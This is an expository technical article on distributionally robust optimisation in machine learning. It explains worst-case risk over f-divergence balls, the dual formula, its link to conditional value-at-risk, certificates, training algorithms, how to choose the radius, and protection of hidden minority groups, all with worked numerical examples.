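# Learning models with uniform performance through distributionally robust optimisation

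## Shifted populations and the worst-case loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a model to perform acceptably on a range of populations, including ones that differ from the population behind its training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas DRO minimises the largest expected loss over all populations within a chosen distance of the training one. The usual motivation is that a model can perform well on average but very poorly for some people. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of speech recognisers, which have high overall accuracy but make systematically more errors on minority accents. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2021) proved the central guarantees for how well the method works with a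 finite sample.

### What an average hides

A loss function ℓ(θ; Z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example Z. In prediction problems, Z is a pair (X, Y) of an input and a label, and the loss might be the squared error, or 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)], is the average loss over the training population P. Since P is unknown, the standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on a sample Z_1, …, Z_n from P.

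Minimising average loss can leave a minority with a high loss, as in a small example that Hashimoto and colleagues use in several variants. Suppose 90% of users are at −1 and 10% are at +1. The model uses a single number θ for everyone, and a user at Z has loss |θ − Z|. For θ between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 + 0.8θ, so minimising it gives θ = −1. The majority then has loss 0 and the minority has loss 2, for an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. At θ = 0, every user would have loss 1.

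An average loss of 0.2 looks excellent even though one user in ten is getting a loss of 2. The minority does not have to be small for this to happen, because with this loss function θ also goes to the larger group when the split is 51 to 49.

The same model's expected loss rises from 0.2 to 1 in a population where the two groups are equally common, though neither the model nor any user has changed. A neglected minority in the training population and a change of population after training are therefore the same problem mathematically, since the minority on its own is a population with a different mix.

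### Measuring the size of a shift

Call the new population Q. The likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP is the factor by which Q reweights each kind of example relative to P. If the minority grows from 10% to 50%, L is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for minority users and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the rest. The ratio always averages to 1 under P, and it turns an expected loss under Q into a weighted one under P:

E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] = E_P[L(Z) ℓ(θ; Z)].

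This only works if every kind of example in Q has nonzero probability under P, because reweighting can make rare examples common but cannot add new ones.

An f-divergence compresses the ratio into one number. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)].

With no shift, L is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Otherwise it cannot be negative, because f is convex and L averages to 1. Duchi and Namkoong work mostly with the Cressie–Read family, which has one function for each order k:

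f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Since L averages to 1, the divergence of order k simplifies to (E_P[L^k] − 1) / (k(k − 1)). At k = 2 this is the chi-square divergence, ½E_P[(L − 1)²]. As k falls to 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E_P[L log L]. The factor ½ is a convention that Hashimoto and colleagues don't follow, so a radius r in their paper is a radius of r/2 here.

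The order k sets how heavily the divergence penalises large ratios. The table gives the divergence from the 90/10 population when the minority's share rises to 20%, 50% or 100%.

| Minority share under Q | KL (k = 1) | Chi-square (k = 2) | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.89 | 5.13 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 4.50 | 83.25 |

The three measures are close for the mild shift but differ by a factor of more than thirty for the extreme one. A statement such as "within divergence 1 of the training population" therefore means little without a value for k. In this example, it covers minority shares up to about 69% under KL, 52% under chi-square and 34% at k = 4.

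### The worst-case risk and the robust estimator

The divergence ball of radius ρ around P is the set of all populations Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. The worst-case risk of a model is its largest expected loss over that ball:

R_k(θ; P) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] : D_{f_k}(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

In terms of the likelihood ratio L, the worst-case risk is the largest value of E_P[Lℓ] over all non-negative functions L that average to 1 and satisfy E_P[f_k(L)] ≤ ρ. The worst L puts extra weight where the model's loss is high, so the worst-case risk also measures the upper tail of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong make this connection exact with a dual formula.

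In the two-group example, the minority's share determines Q. A chi-square ball of radius ρ allows that share to rise to 0.1 + √(0.18ρ), capped at 1. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 40%, so the model at θ = −1 has worst-case risk 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This is still better than the model at θ = 0, which has loss 1 on every mix. At ρ = 2 the limit is 70%, the worst-case risk at θ = −1 rises to 1.4, and θ = 0 becomes the better choice. The change happens at ρ ≈ 0.89, where the ball first includes an even split. A modeller who uses the robust objective with too small a radius can therefore get the same model that ERM would give.

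In practice P is unknown, and the modeller substitutes the training sample, written P̂_n, which puts weight 1/n on each example. A distribution in the ball around P̂_n is then a list of weights q_1, …, q_n that sum to 1, with likelihood ratios nq_i. For chi-square the constraint reads

(1/2n) Σ (nq_i − 1)² ≤ ρ,

and the empirical worst-case risk R_k(θ; P̂_n) is the largest weighted loss Σ q_i ℓ(θ; Z_i) that such weights can produce. The robust estimator is the θ that minimises this quantity. At ρ = 0 all the weights stay at 1/n and the estimator is ERM. If the loss is convex in θ, so is the robust objective, because every weighted average of convex functions is convex and so is the maximum over all of them.

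The empirical worst-case risk differs from the true one because the ball around the sample contains only reweightings of the n training examples, while the ball around P may contain populations in which most of the loss falls on examples not seen in training. A low empirical worst-case risk therefore does not by itself bound the true one, and Duchi and Namkoong's theorems are mainly about controlling the difference.

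### What uniform performance means

By definition, a model's worst-case risk satisfies

E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ R_k(θ; P) for every Q in the ball.

Duchi and Namkoong call this behaviour uniform performance. A single number bounds the expected loss on every population, so nobody has to specify in advance which one the model will be used on. The model that minimises the worst-case risk has the smallest such bound.

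The bound covers only the average loss within each population, so individual users may do much worse. It doesn't require equal losses across populations or make the robust model better than the ERM model on each of them. In the example with ρ = 2, the robust choice θ = 0 has loss 1 everywhere, while θ = −1 does better on every population with a minority share below one half, including the original one, where its loss is 0.2. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their formulation carries no automatic guarantee of improving on ERM for shifts other than the worst one.

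The bound gives minority groups a guarantee that average loss cannot. Hashimoto and colleagues suppose that P is a mixture of groups whose identities and sizes are unknown, apart from a lower limit on the size of the smallest. They prove that the worst-case risk over a large enough chi-square ball is at least as large as the expected loss of every group, because each group, taken alone, is a population inside the ball. Keeping the worst-case risk low therefore keeps every group's expected loss low, even without records of who belongs to which group.

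The bound's usefulness depends on how tight it is. It is tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss, but loose when a group that does well on average contains a small tail of people with high losses. The worst reweighting then concentrates on that tail, which may not correspond to any group of interest.

### Known targets and contaminated data

In domain adaptation, the modeller has data from a known target population, often without labels, and can use it to estimate the likelihood ratio L for that target. She then trains the model by minimising the reweighted loss E_P[Lℓ]. Duchi and Namkoong describe their problem as the same reweighting with no known target, so the worst L in the ball replaces the true one. This makes sense when nobody can collect target data in advance, but otherwise it needlessly guards against many shifts that the data would have ruled out.

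The case of known groups lies between the two. Here the modeller can directly minimise the largest of the groups' expected losses. Duchi (2020), in *Tutorial*, presents this approach alongside the search for the worst subpopulation. Minimising the largest group loss requires groups defined in advance and, usually, a record of who belongs to each. These records are often missing, sometimes for legal reasons. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that US lenders are not allowed to ask loan applicants about race except to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination rules.

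DRO is also easily confused with robust statistics, an older subject. In the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data come from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, where H is an unknown source of bad observations, and the aim is to recover a parameter of the clean distribution P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by the order of events. In Huber's setting, the data are contaminated before the statistician acts, so she looks for a favourable correction, minimising the loss over both the model and the distribution. In DRO, the data are clean but the population changes after she has committed to a model, so she prepares for an unfavourable change by choosing the model that minimises the maximum loss over distributions.

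Robustness in Huber's sense and DRO can call for opposite treatment of the same data. With absolute loss, the ERM solution in the two-group example is the median, a standard robust estimator in Huber's sense because a stray 10% of the data cannot move it from −1. This is desirable if those points are recording errors, but if they are people, it is the failure that DRO is meant to repair. We can't tell which they are from the numbers alone, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and reject outliers.

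Duchi and Namkoong called for closer study of how the two kinds of robustness relate, and recent work has begun this. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) considers a training distribution corrupted by contamination, followed by a further shift at test time. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) turns Huber's contamination set into a DRO objective. This requires care because the worst-case risk is infinite when the loss is unbounded and the contamination can place its mass anywhere.

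### Where the results come from

The worst-case approach predates its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In operations research, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, used divergence balls as confidence sets for probabilities estimated from data, and showed that the resulting problems are tractable for most of the usual divergences. Their ball represents uncertainty about P, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong keep ρ fixed, because the population may later change, however much data is collected from P.

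Duchi and Namkoong released their work as a preprint in 2018 and published it in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021. It covers shifts in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. They proved upper bounds on how far the robust estimator's worst-case risk can exceed the best achievable, and lower bounds showing that no other method can improve the dependence on the sample size n by more than logarithmic factors. The rates depend on the conjugate exponent k* = k/(k − 1), which is 2 for chi-square and grows without limit as k approaches 1, so protection against a wider class of shifts can require more data.

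In 2018, Hashimoto, Namkoong and colleagues applied the chi-square version to hidden minority groups. They also studied what happens when a company retrains its model on the users who remain. Users who get poor results tend to leave, so their group supplies less of the next round's data, and a model trained by ERM then performs even worse for them. They show that if the worst-case risk stays low enough in each round, a group's share of users cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

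Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong narrowed the set of shifts in a 2020 preprint (revised in 2022), letting the distribution of inputs change while the distribution of the label given the input stays fixed. For subpopulations of the same minimum size, the worst-case loss over shifts in inputs alone is never larger than over shifts in inputs and labels together. It is usually smaller, because a reweighting can no longer single out the examples whose labels happen to give a high loss.

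## Worst-case loss as a measure of tail loss

Computing the worst-case risk from its definition means searching over every population in the divergence ball. Duchi and Namkoong replace that search with a minimisation over a single number η:

R_k(θ; P) = inf_η { c_k (E_P[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)_+^{k*}])^{1/k*} + η }, with c_k = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^{1/k}.

Here (x)_+ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and k* = k/(k − 1) is the conjugate exponent. The formula, known as the dual, holds for every order k > 1 and every radius ρ > 0. Because P is the only population in the formula, a model's worst-case loss on shifted populations depends only on the distribution of its loss over the training population, and mostly on the upper tail of that distribution.

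### Where the formula comes from

The upper bound takes only a few lines. Let Q be any population in the ball, with likelihood ratio L, and let η be any number. Since L averages to 1 under P,

E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)_+].

The inequality holds because L is never negative, so replacing the negative values of ℓ − η with 0 can only raise the average. Hölder's inequality then separates the two factors:

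E_P[L(ℓ − η)_+] ≤ (E_P[L^k])^{1/k} (E_P[(ℓ − η)_+^{k*}])^{1/k*}.

The divergence of order k equals (E_P[L^k] − 1)/(k(k − 1)). If it is at most ρ, then E_P[L^k] is at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ, and the first factor is at most c_k. So every choice of η gives an upper bound on the loss of every population in the ball, and the infimum over η gives the tightest of these bounds.

Some population Q in the ball attains that lowest upper bound. Equality in both steps requires L to be 0 wherever the loss is below η and proportional to (ℓ − η)^{1/(k−1)} above it, and Q must lie on the edge of the ball. This Q lies on the edge exactly when the derivative of the dual objective with respect to η is zero. The exception is a ball large enough to include a population made up entirely of the highest-loss examples. In that case the best η is the maximum loss, which is also the worst-case risk.

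Duchi and Namkoong take a different route. They start from a dual that holds for any f-divergence and has a second variable λ, the multiplier on the divergence constraint:

R_f(θ; P) = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of { λ E_P[f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η },

where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t. For the Cressie–Read family they can solve for the best λ explicitly, and substituting it leaves the formula in η alone.

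### One example, both ways

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of examples, so its loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Take the chi-square divergence (k = 2) and ρ = 0.5.

The direct calculation asks how far a shift inside the ball can raise the error rate. Uneven weights among the misclassified examples, or among the rest, would only add divergence, because f is convex. The misclassified tenth can therefore grow exactly as far as the 10% minority in the two-group example, to a share of

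0.1 + √(2ρ · 0.1 · 0.9) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

For the dual, c_2 = √(1 + 2ρ) = √2. At η = −0.2 the two values of ℓ − η are 1.2 and 0.2, so

√2 · √(0.1 · 1.2² + 0.9 · 0.2²) − 0.2 = √2 · √0.18 − 0.2 = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Other values of η give valid but looser ceilings, such as 0.45 at η = 0 and 0.61 at η = −1.

The same algebra works for any loss distribution when the ball is small enough. For a chi-square ball, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus √(2ρ · variance), as long as η = mean − √(variance/(2ρ)) is no higher than the smallest loss. *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (Namkoong and Duchi, 2016) uses a version of this relation for another purpose, with a ball that shrinks as the sample grows, so that the robust objective becomes ordinary training with a convex penalty on variance.

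### Which losses count

A loss below η contributes nothing to the dual formula, because (ℓ − η)_+ is 0. Examples with such losses have zero weight in the worst population, and their losses could change without affecting the worst-case risk if they stayed below η.

The worst-case risk excludes part of the population only once the ball is large enough. In the classifier example, η is −0.2, which is below both possible losses, and correctly classified examples keep two thirds of their original weight. The table shows the effect of the ball's size for a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, again with chi-square.

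| Radius ρ | Best η | Share of P with positive weight | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.41 | 100% | 0.59 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 27% | 0.91 |

At ρ = 0.5, the third of the population with the lowest losses gets zero weight. Above the threshold η, the weight rises linearly with the loss, from 0 at η to 3 at the highest loss.

In general, the weight grows like (ℓ − η)^{1/(k−1)}, so it is proportional to the excess loss at k = 2, to its square at k = 1.5 and to its cube root at k = 4. A low k therefore puts much more of the weight on the most extreme losses, which can make the worst-case risk infinite. Suppose the chance of a loss above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The mean and variance are finite, so the chi-square risk (k = 2) is finite. But at k = 1.5 the conjugate exponent is 3, and because the third moment is infinite, the worst-case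 risk is infinite at every positive radius. KL divergence requires even lighter tails, and Duchi and Namkoong note that its worst-case risk is finite only when the loss has a moment generating function, which roughly means that large losses must become exponentially rare.

### Conditional value-at-risk

As k grows, the exponent 1/(k − 1) approaches 0. In the limit, all examples with losses above the threshold η have equal weight and the rest have none. The resulting measure is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which was used in finance long before it was used in machine learning.

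The limit needs some care, because c_k tends to 1 if ρ stays fixed while k grows. The ball then closes in on P and only the mean loss is left. To reach CVaR, one has to let ρ grow along with k so that c_k stays at a chosen value 1/α, with α between 0 and 1. The constraint (E_P[L^k])^{1/k} ≤ 1/α then becomes a cap, L ≤ 1/α, on the ratio itself. The conjugate exponent becomes 1, and the dual formula reads

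CVaR_α(θ; P) = inf_η { (1/α) E_P[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)_+] + η }.

This equals the mean loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a proportion α of P. To prove this, we call Q a subpopulation of proportion β if P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′ for some distribution Q′.

These subpopulations are exactly the distributions Q whose ratio L is at most 1/α. If P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′ with β ≥ α, then βQ never exceeds P, so L ≤ 1/β ≤ 1/α. Conversely, suppose L ≤ 1/α with α < 1. Then Q′ = (P − αQ)/(1 − α) has no negative probabilities and totals 1, so Q is a subpopulation of proportion α. Duchi and colleagues give this argument in their work on shifts in the inputs.

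It remains to find the largest value of E_P[Lℓ] over ratios that lie between 0 and 1/α and average to 1. For any η,

E_P[Lℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(ℓ − η)_+],

so no subpopulation of proportion at least α has a mean loss above CVaR_α. To reach the bound, let η be the 1 − α quantile of the loss. Set L to 1/α for losses above η and to 0 for losses below it. Examples with a loss of exactly η share whatever constant makes L average to 1. Then L(ℓ − η) equals (1/α)(ℓ − η)_+ for every example, and the inequality becomes an equality.

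The worst subpopulation is the fraction α of people with the highest losses. In a finite sample, this fraction may not be a whole number of people, in which case one person's loss is only partly counted. With ten people whose losses are 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 and α = 0.25, the worst quarter is two and a half people, and its mean loss is (1.0 + 0.9 + ½ · 0.8)/2.5 = 0.92.

Minimising CVaR can protect real groups, even though the worst subpopulation need not match any group of interest and changes with the model. Duchi and Namkoong study data from several hidden groups, each with its own centre and the same Gaussian noise, where the model must choose one point under squared error. At α = 1, the solution is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As α falls to 0, the solution moves to the centre of the smallest ball containing all the group centres, whatever the groups' sizes. With 90%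 of people centred at −1 and 10% at +1, it moves from −0.8 to 0. A modeller who knew the groups and minimised the largest group loss would get the same answer. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for linear regression.

### Other divergences as mixtures of CVaRs

The chi-square risk in the classifier example is a weighted average of CVaRs. The worst population gives weight 4 to the misclassified tenth and weight 2/3 to everyone else, which is the same as spreading two thirds of the total weight evenly over the whole population and adding the remaining third to the worst tenth. The whole population has mean loss 0.1 and the worst tenth has mean loss 1, so the risk is 2/3 · 0.1 + 1/3 · 1 = 0.4, as before.

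Every f-divergence risk is the largest value among the mixtures of CVaRs, at different values of α, that the divergence ball permits. This is called the Kusuoka representation. It holds because the worst reweighting of the population never gives less weight to a higher loss. Such a reweighting is a sum of layers, possibly infinitely many, each of which spreads weight evenly over everyone above some loss. The average loss over one layer is a CVaR, so the average loss under the whole reweighting is a mixture of CVaRs. Duchi and Namkoong interpret this as drawing a subpopulation size at random and then measuring the loss of the worst subpopulation of that size.

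Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, state the theorem for risk measures that are coherent and law invariant. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms. Two of these axioms are that a model with a lower loss on every example cannot have a higher risk, and that measuring the loss in different units only rescales the risk. Dommel and Pichler (2020), in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*, prove that f-divergence risks are coherent and lie between the mean loss and the maximum loss. They also show that, for non-negative losses, doubling the radius at most doubles the worst-case risk.

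Law invariance means that the risk depends only on the distribution of the loss, not on which examples have high losses. The dual formula shows that this holds for f-divergences. Duchi's tutorial states Kusuoka's theorem for any collection of distributions, which is too broad. For example, if the collection contains only a known target population, the risk is the expected loss on that population, which depends on which examples have high losses.

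The worst mixture in the representation changes with the loss distribution, so a radius does not correspond to a single subpopulation size. At ρ = 0.5, the chi-square risk equals the CVaR at α = 0.25 for the classifier, but at α = 0.44 for the loss spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any rule for converting α to ρ must therefore either be conservative or assume something about the losses.

### Certificate and optimality

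A model's expected loss on Q is guaranteed to be at most R_k(θ; P) if Q has a likelihood ratio with respect to P and its divergence from P is at most ρ.

Neither premise depends on how the modeller chose θ, so the guarantee holds whether the model was trained by ERM, trained robustly or picked at random. The worst-case risk thus gives any model a certificate, a numerical ceiling on its expected loss for every Q in the ball. For a classifier that errs 10% of the time, the chi-square ceiling is 0.4 at ρ = 0.5, but at ρ = 4.5 it reaches 1 and is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. The ceiling bounds the expected loss rather than the regret relative to the best model for Q, so a high value may only mean that some populations are hard for every model.

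If robust training finds a θ* that minimises R_k(θ; P) over a class of models, then no model in the class has a lower worst-case loss over the populations in the ball. R_k(θ*; P) is also the tightest possible bound on the loss of θ* across the ball, because some population in the ball reaches it. A larger class might still contain a model with a much lower worst-case loss.

Even when the worst-case risk provides a good certificate for a model, proving that the model minimises it can add nothing to ERM. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the error rate determines the whole distribution of the loss, and the worst-case risk never falls as the error rate rises. Any model with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case risk, whatever the radius. For example, a second classifier with a 5% error rate has a worst-case risk of 0.27 at ρ = 0.5, against 0.4 for the first,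 but ERM would also select it over the first.

Duchi and Namkoong give a more benign case, in which one model's loss is stochastically smallest, meaning that for every threshold its chance of exceeding that threshold is no higher than any other model's. That model then minimises the worst-case risk for every f-divergence. This happens in linear regression when the true relationship is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. It also happens when inputs and outcome are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, even if the modeller doesn't assume that the true relationship is linear. In both cases the robust solution for the population is the ordinary least-squares one. The robust objective makes a difference when one model does better on typical examples and another does better on hard ones.

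The certificate and the optimality claim are both about the true population P, so a modeller who has only a sample needs to allow for sampling error before giving a number for the ceiling.

### Inputs that the training population lacks

The first premise, that Q has a likelihood ratio, fails if Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P. Dommel and Pichler follow the usual convention and set the divergence to infinity in that case, which puts Q outside every ball of finite radius.

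Suppose a speech recogniser's training population has no speakers with a certain accent, but such speakers make up 1% of its users after release. No choice of ρ gives a certificate for the whole population of users. This is reasonable, since the model's losses under P give no information about how well it handles the accent.

An accent that is merely rare under P causes a milder version of the problem. If its share rises from p under P to q, the chi-square divergence is (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Raising the share from one in a thousand to 1% gives a divergence of only 0.04. Raising it from one in a million to 1% gives about 50, and the divergence grows without limit as p falls to 0. KL divergence grows far more slowly and is only 0.08 for the second shift. A training sample of 100,000 would probably contain no speakers with an accent whose share is one in a million, so the certificate would be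 hard to compute even where it exists.

The premise concerns whole examples (X, Y), so familiar inputs with unfamiliar labels can also violate it. If every email of a certain type is legitimate under P but some are spam under Q, the divergence is infinite because that type of email never has the label "spam" under P. If even a small share of those emails were spam under P, the divergence would be finite.

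When losses have an upper limit B, part of the certificate still holds. If a share ε of Q consists of new kinds of example and the rest, taken as a distribution of its own, lies within the ball, then the expected loss on Q is at most (1 − ε)R_k(θ; P) + εB. For error rates, B is 1, so if new speakers make up 1% of Q, the bound rises by at most 0.01. For an unbounded loss there is no similar guarantee, because the loss on the new examples could be arbitrarily large. Balls based on distances between examples, such as Wasserstein balls, can contain populations with new inputs, but Duchi and Namkoong point out that they are computationally harder to use.

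### Finding the robust estimator

The dual formula turns the min-max problem into a single minimisation over θ and η. If the loss is convex in θ, the objective is jointly convex in θ and η, because ℓ − η is jointly convex and taking the positive part and then the k*-norm preserves convexity. For small problems, Duchi and Namkoong solve the dual directly with a standard convex solver.

For larger datasets, the paper uses gradient descent on the empirical worst-case risk. Each step computes the current losses, finds the worst-case weights q_1, …, q_n by bisection, and moves θ against the weighted gradient Σ q_i ∇ℓ(θ; Z_i). The step needs no derivative of the weights, because they already maximise the weighted loss. Robust training therefore resembles ordinary training on reweighted examples, except that the weights change as the model does. The drawback is that every step must go through all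 n examples.

Ordinary training avoids that computation with stochastic gradients, which use one example or a small batch at a time. The general dual in (θ, η, λ) is an average over examples, so stochastic gradients can be applied to it, but Namkoong and Duchi explain that their variance explodes as λ approaches 0 and report that the versions they tried all failed. They instead treat the problem as a game between one player who adjusts the model and another who adjusts the weights. For chi-square, a search tree keeps the extra work per step proportional to log n. However, their bound on the number of steps includes the sum Σ f(nq_i), which stays constant in the shrinking ball they consider but can grow in proportion to n when the radius is fixed, as it must be to protect against shifts.

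*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon et al., 2020) solves the fixed-radius problem for convex losses with mini-batches. The method draws a batch, finds the worst reweighting within it, and takes a gradient step on the reweighted batch. On average, the batch's worst-case loss is lower than the worst-case loss on the full data. With only one example in a batch, there is nothing to reweight, and the method reduces to ERM. The bias shrinks as the batch grows, and the paper bounds it in terms of the batch size alone. The paper also analyses a multilevel method that mixes many small batches with a few large ones, which removes most of the bias while keeping the average computation low.

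As a result, the number of gradient evaluations the methods need for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the number of parameters. This was the first such guarantee for chi-square balls. For CVaR, the number grows in proportion to 1/α, rather than 1/α² as in earlier guarantees. In the 2020 experiments, the methods were 9 to 36 times more efficient than full-batch training.

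For neural networks, the loss is not convex in θ. The modeller can still run the same reweighted steps, but they may stop at a model that does not minimise the worst-case risk. She therefore cannot claim that the model is optimal, but she can still compute the certificate for any model that training produces.

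## Choosing the divergence radius

Robust training protects against every shift inside the divergence ball, but the modeller has to choose the ball's radius, ρ. If ρ is too small, the population she later meets may lie outside the ball, where the certificate does not apply. If ρ is too large, the model loses accuracy on likely populations in exchange for protection against unlikely ones. A divergence has no natural unit, so she needs a way to derive ρ from something she knows, such as the size of the smallest group she wants to protect.

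### From a group's size to a radius

Suppose the ball should include every subpopulation that makes up at least a proportion α of P. The likelihood ratio L of such a subpopulation is at most 1/α, so L^k = L · L^{k−1} ≤ α^{1−k}L. Since L averages to 1, it follows that E_P[L^k] ≤ α^{1−k}. Putting this into the divergence of order k gives the radius

ρ = (α^{1−k} − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

No smaller radius covers all of these subpopulations if some group has proportion exactly α and shares no examples with the rest of the population. For that group, L is 1/α on its members and 0 elsewhere, so the inequality becomes an equality. For groups smaller than half the population, Hashimoto and colleagues state a chi-square radius larger than this minimum.

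| Smallest proportion α | KL (k = 1) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 2 | 10.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.88 | 4.5 | 83.25 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.63 | 9.5 | 666.58 |

Radii for different orders k are not comparable. Solving the formula for α gives α = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^{−1/(k−1)}, so a radius of 4.5 covers subpopulations down to 5% at k = 1.5, 10% at k = 2 and 26% at k = 4. Varying k at a fixed radius therefore also changes the size of the smallest subpopulation covered.

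Duchi and Namkoong describe the ball as growing when k falls, which is right for large shifts, but the table shows an exception at α = 0.5. At k = 2, a radius of 0.5 covers every subpopulation that makes up half the population. At k = 1.5 it does not, because a lower k penalises large ratios less and removing people from the population more.

The ball also contains every mixture of the subpopulations it covers, because an average of ratios that are at most 1/α is also at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, a group that makes up 10% of the training population can make up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the new population.

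### What else the ball contains

The formula guarantees that the ball is large enough, but the ball also holds populations that are not subpopulations of proportion α. Consider a group that makes up 1% of P. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, no one's weight can rise more than tenfold, so the group's share is at most 10%. The chi-square ball for the same α has radius 4.5 and allows a share of

0.01 + √(2 · 4.5 · 0.01 · 0.99) ≈ 0.31.

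In other words, some people's weight can rise by a factor of 31, provided there are few enough of them.

By Hölder's inequality, the ball for α can raise a group of proportion p < α to at most a (p/α)^{1/k*} share of the total weight. At p = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the exact maximum is 64% under KL, 42% at k = 1.5, 31% at k = 2 and 18% at k = 4. It approaches CVaR's 10% as k grows.

These extra populations raise the worst-case risk. The classifier that errs on 10% of examples has an error rate of 20% on its worst half. At ρ = 0.5, the smallest chi-square radius that covers every half of the population, its worst-case risk is 0.4, which is twice as high. Duchi and Namkoong remark that it is hard to connect a subpopulation size precisely to a divergence ball, and the formula connects them in one direction only. A modeller who cares only about subpopulations of proportion α can minimise CVaR directly,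 without choosing a radius.

### Very small and very large radii

At ρ = 0 the ball contains only P, and the worst-case risk is the average loss. For small ρ and a bounded loss, it is approximately

mean loss + √(2ρ · variance of the loss)

for every order k, because all the functions f_k have the same curvature at a ratio of 1. The square root means that even a small radius has a noticeable effect. A radius of 0.01 adds about 14% of a standard deviation, which takes the classifier's risk from 0.10 to 0.142.

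At the other extreme, the objective on n training examples becomes the largest single loss. Putting all the weight on one example gives it a ratio of n, so this happens for every model once ρ reaches

(n^{k−1} − 1) / (k(k − 1)),

which is the earlier formula with α = 1/n. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 41 at k = 1.5, 499.5 at k = 2 and 83 million at k = 4. A radius of 50 would thus train the model entirely on its worst example at k = 1.5, while at k = 2 the weight would still have to cover at least ten examples. If several examples tie for the largest loss, the objective reaches that loss at a smaller radius.

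Between these extremes, a larger radius lets the objective depend on fewer examples. With 1,000 examples, k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, the worst-case weights can be zero on all but 100 of them. A larger radius therefore makes the worst-case risk harder to estimate, and the error bounds depend on ρ through the factor c_k.

### Hidden groups as α falls to 0

Minimising the largest single loss is seldom the aim, because that loss may come from a recording error. Duchi and Namkoong's hidden-group results for mean estimation and linear regression give a better reason for strong robustness. As α falls to 0, the model that minimises CVaR tends to the minimax model, which has the smallest possible loss on the worst-off group. They say similar results hold for the higher-order risks as ρ grows.

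In mean estimation, the largest losses come from people far from the chosen point θ. In one dimension with unit noise variance, a member of a group centred at distance d from θ lies more than r away with probability roughly e^{−(r−d)²/2}. For two groups at distances d₁ > d₂, the ratio of these probabilities grows like e^{r(d₁−d₂)}. As r increases, this ratio outweighs any fixed difference in group size, so members of the farthest group eventually make up almost all of the tail. Minimising the tail loss then moves θ towards that group until no single group is farthest.

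The best θ approaches its limit slowly as α shrinks. In the example with 90% of people centred at −1 and 10% at +1, it moves from −0.8 towards 0, but numerical calculation gives about −0.64 at α = 0.1 and −0.44 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.1, only 38% of the worst tenth belong to the minority, and the rest are majority members with unusually large noise. Setting α to the minority's true size therefore bounds the minority's expected loss but leaves the model much closer to the average solution than to the minimax one.

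In the regression result, group v has inputs X from N(0, Σ_v) and labels Y = Xᵀθ_v + noise of variance σ_v². The number of groups can be infinite. At α = 1 the solution is ordinary least squares, and as α falls to 0 it tends to the θ that minimises

max over v of { (θ − θ_v)ᵀΣ_v(θ − θ_v) + σ_v² }.

The reason is similar to that for mean estimation. Within each group the prediction error is Gaussian with the variance in braces, and the group with the largest variance dominates the tail.

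The term σ_v² can make this limit undesirable, because no choice of θ reduces it. Suppose there is one input of variance 1, and a quiet group has coefficient −1 and noise variance 0.01, while a noisy group has coefficient +1 and noise variance 5. The minimax choice is θ = 1, which matches the noisy group's coefficient. The quiet group's expected squared error is then 4.01, compared with 0.01 at θ = −1, even if the quiet group makes up 99% of the population.

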